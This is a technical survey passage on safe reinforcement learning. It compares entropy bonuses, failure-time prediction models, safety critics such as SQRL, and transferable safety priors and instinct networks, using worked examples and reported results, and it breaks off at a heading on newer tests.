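One driver crosses the meadow and the plain, and another crosses the wood and the plain. Each of these places has three viable actions, so both policies score ln 3 + ln 3 = ln 9. But if a fault makes every action random, the first driver never falls, while the second lands on the ledge with probability 2/3 and then falls with probability 2/3, a total risk of 4/9. If the wood had a fourth action that also led to the ledge, the second driver would score ln 12 and wrongly rank above the first.

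Massiani and colleagues replace ln Λ with the entropy of the policy's own choices and add it up along the journey, discounting later steps:

S(s, π) = E_π[H(π(· | s₀)) + γH(π(· | s₁)) + …], where s₀ = s.

They call one safe policy less S-robust than another if its S is no higher from any viable state. An action now adds to a policy's entropy only if the policy takes it with some probability, and the action's consequences then also affect S. Without discounting, the highest S a safe policy can achieve in the mountain example is the logarithm of the number of safe action sequences. There are 3 × 3 = 9 through the meadow but only 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 through the wood, so the meadow's best score is higher, at ln 9 ≈ 2.20 against ln 5 ≈ 1.61. With the fourth action, the wood still has only six safe sequences.

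However, S doesn't distinguish between the two drivers, because each follows a fixed route and so has an entropy of 0 at every step. Massiani and colleagues compare the best scores of policies that pass through S2 with the best scores of policies that pass through S3. Like least risk, a best score over all safe policies depends on the state and not on any particular policy. The entropy of a given policy corresponds to policy risk.

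They also suggest a repair that keeps Λ. It rates each state by the ln Λ that an agent choosing viable actions at random would collect from there on, then adds up the ratings along a policy's path. Without discounting, the meadow is rated ln 3 + ln 3 = 2.20 and the wood ln 3 + ⅓ ln 3 = 1.46. But computing the ratings is itself a reinforcement-learning problem.

The counterexample rules out the sum of ln Λ as an objective for policies, but it doesn't rule out every measure that ignores the agent's policy. Λ still correctly describes a single state. The wood has three actions after which the driver can still avoid a fall, and Λ_Q shows that two of them lead to a state with only one such action.

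### Rewarding entropy during training

Massiani and colleagues use S as a bonus during training. The agent maximises

return + αS,

where the temperature α sets the weight of the bonus. Algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) already do this, usually to encourage exploration. If the agent may take only viable actions, it can earn little entropy next to a cliff, so it tends to avoid the cliff's edge and the states that lead there.

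A higher temperature never makes the optimal policy less S-robust. Let π_α and π_β be optimal for temperatures α < β, and write G for expected return. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own temperature:

G(π_α) + αS(π_α) ≥ G(π_β) + αS(π_β)

G(π_β) + βS(π_β) ≥ G(π_α) + βS(π_α)

Adding these gives (β − α)(S(π_β) − S(π_α)) ≥ 0, so S(π_β) is at least S(π_α).

An agent that doesn't know the dynamics can't tell in advance which actions are viable, so Massiani and colleagues replace the ban on unviable actions with a penalty p for failure. Their main theorem covers finite, deterministic problems. For any α > 0 and any positive tolerances δ and ε, there is a threshold such that every penalty above it has two effects:

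- In each viable state, the optimal policy takes any given unviable action with probability at most δ.
- Its probabilities for viable actions differ by less than ε from those of the best policy under the ban.

The probability of an unviable action never reaches 0, because the optimal policy takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value including future entropy and α is the temperature. If two actions' values differ by 5, the agent takes the worse one with probability 0.7% at α = 1 and 27% at α = 5. The penalty must therefore grow with the temperature. If the agent receives the penalty only when it fails, the penalty must also grow exponentially with the time a doomed agent can survive, because discounting shrinks it at every step. But if δ is small enough, the mode of the policy, which always takes the most probable action, is completely safe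 when there are no disturbances.

The mode is also the policy that Massiani and colleagues test for robustness. Its entropy is 0 wherever one action is the most probable, so a high S for the original policy doesn't prove that the mode withstands disturbances. They rely on experiments to link S to the mode's robustness and leave a precise theory to future work.

In a grid world with a cliff between the start and the goal, the mode stayed further from the edge and took longer to reach the goal as the temperature rose. When the agent maximised entropy alone, the mode moved from the left side of the grid to the top-left corner instead of to the goal.

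They then trained SAC on two simulated machines without disturbance and tested the modes with random noise added to each action. The first machine was a pendulum that starts upright and fails if it tilts beyond 90°. Its reward draws it towards a tilt of 40°, where its motor is too weak to prevent failure. The second was a hopper, a one-legged robot that must move forward without falling. The table shows how often the modes avoided failure, averaged over 25 training runs per temperature with 100 test episodes each. Before noise is added, the pendulum's control signal ranges from −2 to 2, and each of the hopper's ranges from −1 to 1.

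| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to ±1.0 | Pendulum, noise up to ±1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

For the pendulum this is strong evidence. At higher temperatures it settled closer to upright, which reduced its reward but left more room for error. The hopper's results are harder to interpret because they varied between training runs, with standard deviations of up to about 45 percentage points. At high temperatures, some hoppers also learned to stand still, which is robust but doesn't accomplish the task. Under the stronger noise, both the pendulum and the hopper did worse at the highest temperature than at a temperature of 0.8.

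These tests cover errors in the agent's actions, which we would expect entropy to help with, given its link to the number of viable actions. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies a bonus for visiting varied states, instead of taking varied actions, under structured changes that affect many neighbouring states together. It proves that the bonus improves robustness to such changes and identifies settings where it performs poorly.

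### When the task requires a narrow path

An entropy bonus can also steer an agent away from the only good route. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) trained a simulated four-rotor drone to follow a path. With simplified dynamics, SAC quickly learned to control it. With more realistic dynamics, SAC always failed, while PPO, a standard algorithm that isn't built around maximising entropy, could succeed from the same starting conditions.

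Their explanation is that hard control tasks pass through states where only a few precise actions work. In a small example, an agent chooses between a good state and a bad one, then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, numbers from −0.1 to 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. An agent that can reliably pick a number from −0.1 to 0.1 should choose the good state.

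With a temperature of 1, the entropy bonus reverses this. For continuous actions, the bonus for choosing evenly from a range is the logarithm of its length. The useful range in the good state has length 0.2, so that state is worth about 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.6. In the bad state the agent can use the whole range, which has length 2, so that state is worth about −1 + ln 2 = −0.3. SAC learned to prefer the bad state, while PPO learned to prefer the good one. More training wouldn't help SAC, because the bad state is the better choice under the objective it maximises.

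If the penalty were larger, with the bad state's reward at −2 instead of −1, the bad state's value would drop to about −1.3 and the good state would again have the higher value. This agrees with the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, which requires the penalty for failure to be large enough for the chosen temperature. The engineer still has to recognise that the −1 marks a failure to be penalised, not just a poor result.

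## Danger estimated from the agent's past experience

An agent can also estimate danger from its own history by recording its trajectories and checking how soon failure followed each state. Mani and colleagues build their estimate this way. An earlier method used a similar record to stop agents from repeating mistakes.

### Remembering old failures

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) examines why agents return to disasters they have already learned to avoid. It studies deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. A DQN trains on a replay buffer, a store of past steps that usually drops the oldest when full. Once the agent has learned to avoid a cliff, its new data contain no falls, and the old falls eventually leave the buffer. Nothing then keeps the network's value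 estimates low near the cliff, so the agent may drift back and fall again. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the record of the penalty leaves the buffer with the fall. Even if the buffer keeps everything, falls become a vanishing share of the data.

Their remedy, called intrinsic fear, is a second network F(s) that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within k steps. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the agent puts the last k states into a danger buffer, which it never empties, and the earlier states into a safe buffer. The DQN's usual training target then loses an amount that depends on the predicted danger of the next state. Leaving out discounting, the new target is

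r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where λ sets the strength of the fear. On two toy problems, agents with intrinsic fear learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. In the Atari game Asteroids they scored higher and lost fewer lives.

F is not a calibrated probability, because half of its training examples come from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer. If the danger buffer holds 1,000 states and the safe buffer 99,000, this equal sampling multiplies the odds of danger by 99. For a state with 15% of its recorded visits in the danger buffer, F then converges to about 0.95 instead of 0.15. This error matters less when F is used as a penalty than it would if F were compared with a limit on risk.

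Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 2 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.02 per step. The guarantee is weak if the only path to the goal runs along a ledge, because even the best policy must then spend much of its time in danger states.

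### Labelling states with the steps to failure

Mani and colleagues replace the yes-or-no prediction with a distribution over the time until failure. At the end of each episode, their method labels every visited state s with δ(s), the number of steps until the agent next reached an unsafe state. If the episode contained no failure, each state gets the label H, the length of a fixed safety horizon. They set H to 80 steps in two navigation tasks and 40 in the others.

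A network called the steps-to-cost model takes s and outputs a probability p_t(s) for each number of steps t from 1 to H, where H stands for "no failure within the horizon". For a state with label δ, the loss is

−ln p_δ(s).

The loss is small when the network gave a high probability to what happened. Mani and colleagues shorten the output to 10 or 20 numbers by grouping the steps into bins of four.

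On ledge B of the mountain road, driving slowly is harmless, and driving fast leads to a fall two steps later with probability 0.3. Suppose the record contains 1,000 crossings, of which 500 were fast and 150 ended in a fall. If the network predicts a fall with probability q, its average loss is −0.15 ln q − 0.85 ln(1 − q). The loss is 0.48 at q = 0.3 and reaches its minimum of 0.42 at q = 0.15, so the network learns to predict the frequency of falls in the record.

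The distribution shows separately how likely a cost is and how soon it would come, while a discounted risk combines the two into one number. With a discount factor of 0.9, a vehicle that always drives fast on B has nearly the same discounted risk as a vehicle with failed brakes that will certainly fall in 14 steps. A steps-to-cost model trained on each vehicle's own journeys would give the fast vehicle a 30% chance of falling within four steps, and the vehicle with failed brakes a 100% chance of falling between steps 13 and 16.

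Mani and colleagues then add the distribution to the policy's input, so the agent chooses its action based on both s and p(s). If the agent sees camera images, they append p(s) to the features that another network extracts from the image. They use no extra penalty or filter, so the agent has to learn how to use p(s).

In principle, the warning p(s) adds no information, because the model computes it from s and a policy that sees s could do the same. By contrast, the remaining budget in *Sauté RL* can add information, because it depends on past costs that the original state may not reveal. The benefit of p(s) must come from making good behaviour easier to learn, which it can do even if it doesn't measure risk correctly.

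A grid world with an island shows how large this benefit can be. The agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, and it sees an image of the whole grid. Mani and colleagues gave one DQN agent the distance to the nearest water cell as an extra input, although the image already contains that information. This agent gave low values to cells beside the water and higher values to cells further inland, and it learned to reach the goal. The agent without the extra input gave low values to every cell and moved back and forth near its starting position, avoiding the water but earning no reward.

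### Results with and without the estimate

In the main experiments, the agents had to learn the estimate during training. In AdroitHandPen, a simulated hand with 24 joints must turn a pen without dropping it. In SafeMetaDrive, a car drives through traffic. In PointGoal1 and PointButton1, both from Safety Gym, a simple robot must reach a place or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Mani and colleagues averaged each result over five training runs with different random seeds. The table compares Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm that limits expected cost, with and without the steps-to-cost model. The percentage changes are calculated from the listed means.

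| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdroitHandPen | Return | 4,154 | 7,176 | +73% |
| AdroitHandPen | Failures in training | 6,667 | 4,797 | −28% |
| SafeMetaDrive | Success rate | 8.8% | 47% | +38 points |
| SafeMetaDrive | Total cost in training | 2,715 | 1,997 | −26% |
| PointGoal1 | Return | 6.25 | 11.63 | +86% |
| PointGoal1 | Cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 | −7% |
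| PointButton1 | Return | 0.91 | 2.21 | +143% |
| PointButton1 | Cost per 100 steps | 1.64 | 1.53 | −7% |

Five runs are few, but Mani and colleagues also tried three other algorithms on the four tasks, and the model improved both the mean performance and the mean safety result in all 16 combinations. If the spreads they list are standard deviations between runs, the drop in AdroitHandPen failures is about four times its standard error, and the gain in PointGoal1 return is about three times its standard error.

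The improvement in the Safety Gym tasks is mostly in reward. The cost limit is 10 per episode, or 1.00 per 100 steps if an episode lasts 1,000 steps. At that episode length, CPO with the model still incurred about one and a half times the permitted cost over all of training.

In a comparison of sensors on PointGoal1, Mani and colleagues report larger cost reductions of 19.67% with laser range readings (LiDAR), 27.47% with depth images and 30.01% with colour images. The mean cost rates in the same table fell by only 7%, 13% and 15%. The reported percentages match the drop divided by the amount by which CPO's rate exceeds 1.00, so they may describe the reduction in excess cost. Returns rose with all three sensors, for example from 2.54 to 8.13 with colour images.

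In AdroitHandPen, Sauté RL had 9,100 failures in training, more than any other method tested, but 6,316 when the steps-to-cost model was added to warn the agent. Mani and colleagues suggest that Sauté RL alone gives no warning because its remaining budget stays the same until the pen has already fallen.

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) independently tested the method with traffic recorded on real roads. They trained five algorithms in a simulator on scenes from two datasets, Waymo Open Motion and NuPlan, and evaluated each agent on 1,000 new scenes.

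| Algorithm | Waymo success | Waymo cost | NuPlan success | NuPlan cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.88 → 0.82 | 2.00 → 1.52 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.90 | 2.03 → 1.54 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.67 → 0.92 | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.52 → 0.71 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 0.82 → 0.83 | 2.61 → 1.60 | 0.92 → 0.74 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.96 → 1.25 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

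The arrows show the change when the model is added. Three algorithms improved on both measures with the Waymo data, but only P3O did with NuPlan. CPO became safer and less successful on both datasets, unlike in the original experiments. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that many of these changes are statistically significant, but their tests compare the 1,000 scenes rather than the four training runs per algorithm, so the tests don't measure how much the results would change if the agents were retrained.

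The model's benefit was clearest when noise was added to the cars' distance sensors. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to over 10 at fairly low noise levels, but with the model it stayed below 3 at every level tested.

### An average over past drivers

Mani and colleagues call their way of training the model "policy-agnostic" because the data come from many policies rather than the current one. But data from many policies don't make an estimate independent of policy. A replay buffer is a mixture of the policies that filled it, as *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) sets out. Leaving the horizon aside, an accurate model trained on that mixture gives

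ρ_D(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) ρ^πᵢ(s),

where wᵢ(s) is the share of the recorded visits to s that policy πᵢ made. *Policy as Data* (2026) describes the same averaging for a different quantity, the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice.

If half of the past crossings of ledge B were fast, the estimated risk is 0.15. The lowest possible risk is 0, and a driver who always crosses fast has a risk of 0.3, so 0.15 is wrong as an estimate of either. It is the risk for a driver who chooses between fast and slow by flipping a coin, and perhaps no such driver ever used the road. If 90% of the crossings had been fast, the estimate for the same ledge would be 0.27.

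Like the risk of any single policy, ρ_D(s) is never below the least risk. A low estimate therefore shows that some policy can avoid failure, at least until the horizon ends, but a high estimate doesn't show that failure is unavoidable. In the example of the car driving along a line of squares towards a wall, suppose every past driver kept a constant speed. Every recorded car at speed 3 then crashed, whether it had two free squares ahead or three. With three, it could have stopped in time, but no driver braked.

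The estimate can also be higher or lower than the current policy's risk, so an engineer can't use it as a bound on that risk. The same is true of RADPO's safety network, which trains on old data too.

For algorithms that learn from the current policy's own journeys, Mani and colleagues keep a separate fixed-size buffer for the steps-to-cost model and discard the oldest data when it is full. They explain that data from very different policies would eventually make the estimate irrelevant to the current policy. Discarding old data is sensible for training, but it makes little sense for a measure of the state alone. If the ledge and the vehicle haven't changed, an old crossing is as informative about the least risk as a new one.

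Suppose the buffer holds the last 1,000 crossings of B, all of them slow, and the vehicle then switches to driving fast. The risk of crossing B rises to 0.3 immediately, but the estimate is only 0.15 after 500 fast crossings and reaches 0.3 after 1,000. The model in effect estimates the risk of recent policies, with a longer delay when the buffer is larger.

Discarding old data could also bring back the problem that intrinsic fear was meant to solve. If the vehicle stops using the ledge, the old falls leave the buffer, and the network must estimate the danger of B from other states. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, keep a separate buffer of unsafe examples for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues retain earlier unsafe steps in a large replay buffer. But bad driving may have caused an old fall,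 so an agent that never discards it may still rate a place as dangerous when it could now cross it safely.

Mani and colleagues tested how much the mixed data matter by comparing three versions of the extra input. The first was the current policy's expected probability of failure. It didn't help CPO, which already learns a similar quantity as its estimate of future cost. The second was a predicted distribution of steps to failure, learned only from the current policy's journeys, and it helped somewhat. The third, used in the full method, learned the same distribution from the journeys of several policies and helped most.

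The distribution for the current policy depends on that policy by design, so its partial success suggests that some of the benefit comes from predicting when failure will happen. The further gain from mixed data could have more than one cause. Mani and colleagues point out that older journeys cover more of the state space and that an estimate based on them changes less from one policy update to the next. Both are good reasons to average over policies, even if the average is not a property of the state.

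### From pressing buttons to reaching a goal

If the estimate described states alone, it should remain useful in another task with the same hazards. Mani and colleagues trained the steps-to-cost model in PointButton1 and used it in PointGoal1. The tasks contain different objects, so their sensor readings differ. To make the inputs compatible, the researchers merged the readings into one scan that gives the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction.

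They first trained a new CPO policy in PointGoal1 with the transferred model frozen. The agent learned faster than plain CPO and met the cost limit sooner, but an agent that trained its own model from scratch reached a higher final return. When the transferred model could keep learning, this gap disappeared, and the agent still met the limit sooner than the one that started from scratch.

When they also transferred the policy, the frozen model again sped up learning compared with transferring the policy alone, and continuing to train the model improved both speed and safety. The frozen model also helped when they changed the permitted cost from 10 to other values. The labels don't include that limit, so the same distribution can be used with strict or lenient limits.

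Mani and colleagues attribute the frozen model's lower final return to the different distribution of costly states in the two tasks. But the model also learned from robots that were trying to press buttons, and they may have moved differently around the same hazards. The experiment can't separate these explanations. To isolate the effect of behaviour, an experimenter would have to leave the hazards in place and change only the goal.

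Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained complete agents on one driving dataset and tested them on the other without further training. They compared agents with and without the steps-to-cost model, using five algorithms and both directions of transfer, for a total of ten comparisons. The model raised the success rate in five and lowered the cost in six, but did both in only two. The best case was CPO trained on Waymo and tested on NuPlan, where the cost fell from 2.13 to 0.86 and the success rate rose from 0.79 to 0.83.

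### Failures beyond the horizon

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that their model can miss a dead end when the failure lies beyond its horizon. For example, a vehicle that can't stop or turn round is at a dead end as soon as it enters a long one-way track that ends at a cliff, so its least risk is 1. But if the cliff is 100 steps away and the horizon is 40, no past journey shows a failure within the horizon, and the model classes the start of the track as safe. The warning appears only when the cliff is less than 40 steps away, which is too late because the vehicle could only have avoided the cliff by staying off the track.

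Lipton and colleagues saw the same problem in their experiments. When k was too small, the fear model flagged only states where catastrophe was already inevitable, and it didn't seem to help. A safety critic can predict danger further ahead, because its repeated updates pass the estimate of danger back from the cliff to the start of the track.

Mani and colleagues argue that such tracks are not typical for most robots, and several examples studied elsewhere support this claim. For instance, a gas turbine at fuel 0.9 with humming 2 is doomed, but it fails within four steps, well inside a horizon of 40.

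A longer horizon doesn't always help. In SafeMetaDrive, the benefit levelled off around 50 steps, and performance then declined slightly, perhaps because the extra input had grown too large. Ju and colleagues found a similar limit for a simulated four-legged robot. They trained a network on flat ground to predict whether the robot would stay up for the next H steps, and used it to correct the robot's actions. In tests with stronger pushes and uneven ground, H = 25 (half a second) was the best compromise. With H = 50, the predictions were harder to learn and could become so conservative that the robot succeeded less often.

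A longer horizon also makes the estimate depend more on the policy. Whether a sliding vehicle falls in the next step depends mostly on its position and speed, since the driver has at most one action to change the outcome. A fall within 50 steps can depend on 50 choices, so the labels depend more on who was driving. Ju and colleagues give distant failures less weight in training because they consider those labels less reliable.

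## Reusing a safety estimate when only the goal changes

When the delivery company starts paying for early arrival, only the reward function changes, so an exact least-risk function provably stays exact.

Take two tasks with the same states, actions, dynamics P and failure set Φ but different rewards. Under a policy π, the probability that the agent passes through a particular sequence of states and actions from s₀ onwards is

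π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) …

This product does not include the reward, so the policy risk ρ^π(s₀), which is the total probability of all sequences that enter Φ, is the same in both tasks. Both tasks also allow the same policies. The least risk ρ*(s), which is the minimum risk over those policies, is therefore the same in both tasks for every state s.

The same argument covers the viability kernel, the margin V and the count of viable actions Λ, because their definitions use only the dynamics and the failure set or margin. It doesn't cover definitions that depend on the reward, such as Hans and colleagues' definition of fatal transitions, which uses a reward threshold.

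The proof also shows the problem with reusing an estimate of policy risk. The risk of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the reward either, but an agent that trains for a new goal ends up with a new policy, and the old estimate applies only to the old policy.

### The error on two ledges

On the shortcut with two ledges in a row, driving slowly is harmless and driving fast causes a fatal slide with probability 0.3 on each ledge. Suppose an engineer trains a critic while the vehicle drives slowly. Its value for driving fast on the first ledge is

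0.3 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3,

because the vehicle in the training data would cross the second ledge with care. If a new goal rewards speed on both ledges, the risk becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

With five ledges, the critic's value for the first would still be 0.3, but the vehicle's real risk would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. The critic overestimates risk when the source policy is the reckless one, as with the "fast" critic that ruled out the safe road.

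Driving slowly is the safest policy here, so the "slow" critic is also the least-risk critic. Its 0.3 is still the correct risk of driving fast once and then as safely as possible, but it isn't the risk of the new vehicle. A safety filter with a limit of 0.2 can still use this number, and will reject driving fast on either ledge. A filter with a limit of 0.4 will permit driving fast on each ledge in turn, and the total risk of 0.51 exceeds the limit, much as the risk of repeated bridge crossings did.

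How wrong an old estimate can be depends on how much the behaviour changes and over how many steps. Suppose that, given the same random numbers, the old and new policies choose the same action with probability at least 1 − κ in every state. Over T steps they then behave identically with probability at least (1 − κ)ᵀ, so their risks of failing within T steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − κ)ᵀ. For κ = 1%, this bound is about 5 percentage points over five steps and 63 over a hundred. An estimate of risk over only a few steps can therefore stay fairly accurate after a modest change of goal, even though it depends on the policy.

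An estimate can also describe a policy that doesn't change with the goal. For example, an estimate of the risk of following a fixed fallback policy stays valid as long as the engineer keeps that policy. *RECREG* (2026) defines its safe set in this way, under a separate safe policy. It contrasts this with *Recovery RL*, whose critic it describes as evaluating the task policy and the recovery policy in combination. That combination changes when the goal changes.

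### SQRL

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this kind of reuse. Its algorithm, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), first trains an agent on a task where failures are tolerable, for instance in a simulator. The safety critic learned during this pre-training then restricts what the agent may try while it learns a second task. Nobody has to list the risky situations beforehand. The agent receives a signal only when it fails, by falling over or dropping an object, which ends the episode.

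The critic's value is 1 in a failure state. Elsewhere it satisfies

Q_safe(s, a) = γ_safe × the average of Q_safe(s′, a′),

where s′ comes from the dynamics, a′ from a policy, and γ_safe is a discount factor. Srinivasan and colleagues saw that the choice of policy matters. If the data include the random behaviour from the start of training, a cautious action can look dangerous because reckless ones followed it. They therefore define the critic for a policy that the critic itself restricts:

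π̄(a | s) is proportional to π(a | s) if Q_safe(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here π is the agent's own policy and ε is the highest risk it may take. The definition is circular, so pre-training alternates between the restricted policy π̄ and the critic. The agent improves π with the SAC algorithm, then runs a few episodes with π̄ and stores them in a small buffer. The critic learns from that buffer, which changes π̄ for the next round. Among the permitted actions, the agent prefers those just below ε, because they give the most information about where the boundary lies.

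In the second phase, fine-tuning, the agent starts from its pre-trained policy and learns from the new reward. At each step it samples several actions, discards those for which the critic's risk estimate is above ε, and picks among the rest in proportion to the probabilities its policy assigns them. If none are left, it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimated risk. The training objective also includes the term ν(ε − Q_safe(s, a)), where ν is an adjustable weight, so that the agent learns to propose permitted actions by itself.

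The default settings were ε = 0.1 and γ_safe = 0.7, so the critic gives little weight to distant failures. A failure that is certain to occur in n steps has the value 0.7ⁿ, which is 0.118 for six steps and 0.082 for seven. Because 0.082 is below ε, even an exact critic would permit an action that makes a fall certain seven steps later.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated domains:

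- In "drunk spider", an agent with noisy movements can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long detour. It fell in only 1% of cases while learning. All the methods compared ended with a good policy, but the others were less safe on the way.
- Minitaur, a four-legged robot, learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning, and plain SAC fell about three times as often.
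- A robot hand with 24 joints learned to rotate a cube by a quarter turn, and the new goal required an extra eighth. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but plain SAC did the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the critic can be overly cautious here.

In the spider domain, the agent went round the pits when the limit ε was 0.05 and straight between them when it was 0.2.

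The theorem guarantees, as the experiments could not, that every policy met during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure below ε. The proof needs an exact critic, pre-training data that cover every state and action of the second task, and at least one action in every safe state that can lead to another safe state. It also assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with probability above ε. The guarantee depends heavily on this last assumption. Leaving discounting aside, it means that an exact critic rejects all such actions, so small permitted risks cannot add up. If a fast vehicle fell straight off each of two ledges with probability 0.3 and ε were 0.4, the assumption would be false and the vehicle's total risk could reach 0.51.

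### Whose risk SQRL's critic measures

The critic is by definition a policy-risk critic, but its estimates are pulled strongly towards the least risk. Suppose a vehicle chooses between driving slowly and driving fast by flipping a coin, and there is again no discounting. With ε = 0.2, the restricted policy can only drive slowly on the second ledge, so the slow drive onto it gets a risk of 0, which is also the least risk. With ε = 0.4, the policy can also drive fast there, so the same slow drive gets a risk of 0.15. The estimate therefore depends on the agent's preferences among the permitted actions, which were shaped by the first task's reward.

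In an appendix, Srinivasan and colleagues report that their implementation actually samples the next action in the critic's target from the unrestricted policy π. They did this because the critic was so pessimistic early in training that it rejected most safe actions. The rollouts still come from π̄, but the target now describes the risk of π. The coin-flipping vehicle's estimated risk is therefore 0.15 at either limit. For a vehicle that drives fast four times in five, the estimate is 0.24, so a filter with a limit of 0.2 blocks the safe road.

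SQRL estimates risk under one policy and reuses that estimate when the goal changes, which worked reasonably well. Its short horizon is a likely reason, since a robot has few chances to behave differently in the next six steps. The new goals were also close to the old ones (a slightly faster run, a slightly larger turn). The results are good evidence that this kind of safety critic still works after small changes of goal, but they don't test it on a goal that requires a quite different way of moving.

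### Actions that are bad for every goal

Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to obtain a warning that doesn't depend on the goal, without using any failure signal. Their tasks share states, actions and dynamics and differ only in reward. They reasoned that an action that is bad for every known goal, such as walking into a wall, will probably be bad for the next goal too.

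The method starts from the action values Q of several tasks the agent has already learned. For each task, an action's undesirability is the gap between its value and the best value in that state, divided by the size of the best value. The method averages this undesirability over the tasks, multiplies the average by a measure of how well the tasks agree, and selects the action if the product exceeds a threshold t.

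For example, in their first grid world, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for bumping into an obstacle, which left it where it was, and −0.1 for every other step. The discount factor was 0.95. Suppose four known goals each lie two steps away, two to the east and two to the west. Ignoring the small noise in the agent's movements, the best value is then 0.85 in all four tasks. Bumping into an obstacle has a value of −0.19, which gives it an undesirability of 1.2 for every goal. A step east has an undesirability of 0 for the two eastern goals and 0.33 for the two western ones, so its score is about 0.16. With t = 0.35, the method selects the bump but not the step east.

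It then infers the rewards that produced the known values, assigns a weighted sum of them to the selected actions and 0 to all others, and learns a new value function, the "domain prior", from these assigned rewards. When the agent is about to explore with an action whose prior value is below the average for that state, it instead picks at random from the better actions with probability 0.95.

The prior is independent of goals only to the extent that the known tasks vary. If all four goals lay four steps to the east, a harmless step west would score 0.44 and enter the prior as well. Its penalty would be small, but could be enough to block the step, because the rule blocks anything below average. Least risk doesn't depend on the variety of known tasks, but learning it requires someone to define failure.

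Karimpanal and colleagues tested the prior on new goals in three environments. In a grid world of 21 × 24 squares, with four known goals and ten trials, most of the selected actions were collisions, but agents with the prior collided less and received more reward than the same agents without it. A method by García and Fernández that starts from a known safe policy did slightly better at first but hardly improved afterwards. In an island world with four known tasks and 15 trials, the prior reduced the number of steps into the water. It also helped in a Safety Gym task with 12 hazards, three known tasks and only three trials. There, a version of PPO with an explicit safety constraint was much safer but learned the task poorly. Unlike the prior, that method receives the violations as a signal.

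They also give a formula for how much an imperfect prior reduces unsafe exploration. With four actions, one of them unsafe, a prior that recognises unsafe actions 90% of the time reduces unsafe exploration to 18% of its usual rate. "Unsafe" here means below average according to a perfect prior, so the formula measures agreement with that prior, not actual harm.

### A second network that can take over

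Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, transfer something closer to a complete safety filter. Their "instinct" network receives the observation together with the action that the policy proposes. It outputs an action of its own and a number m between 0 and 1, and the agent executes

m × the policy's action + (1 − m) × the instinct's action.

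With m = 1 the policy has full control, and with m = 0 the instinct does.

Training the instinct takes two steps. Grbic and Risi first trained a policy to reach a goal in a world without hazards. They then froze that policy, added hazards and trained the instinct alongside it. Since the policy had never learned to avoid anything, it ran into hazards all the time, which gave the instinct plenty of examples. The instinct's reward at each step was

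(1 − 100h) × m × r × 15,

where h is 1 if the agent is in a hazard zone and 0 otherwise, and r is its progress towards the goal. Taking over costs the instinct reward whenever the agent is advancing safely, so it learns to hold back until a hazard is near.

This reward includes the source task's goal, so the instinct is not a pure fallback policy. Taken literally, the formula even rewards the instinct when the agent backs away from the goal through a hazard, because 1 − 100h and r are then both negative. The instinct also trained with only one frozen policy. It is portable because it sees each proposed action and can react to a policy it did not train with.

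Grbic and Risi transferred the trained instinct to two new Safety Gym tasks, pressing the right button and pushing a box to a target. A new policy learned each task from scratch, with the instinct as a safeguard. They assumed that the set of hazardous states stayed the same and that hazards looked the same to the agent's sensors. They compared this setup with a new policy without the instinct and with a policy already trained on the source task.

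On the button task, the protected agent had a median of 608 collisions over ten runs. Each run lasted 300 rounds of about 215 episodes, so this is roughly one collision per hundred episodes. Both alternatives collided far more, although the pre-trained policy had clearly kept some of its skill at avoiding hazards. The protected agent moved more carefully and earned slightly less reward. On the pushing task, it avoided hazards almost completely and earned about as much as the others, while both alternatives had large spikes of collisions. All the agents also received a penalty for entering hazards, so the new policy was learning to avoid them too, and the low totals are not due to the instinct alone.

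### Newer tests

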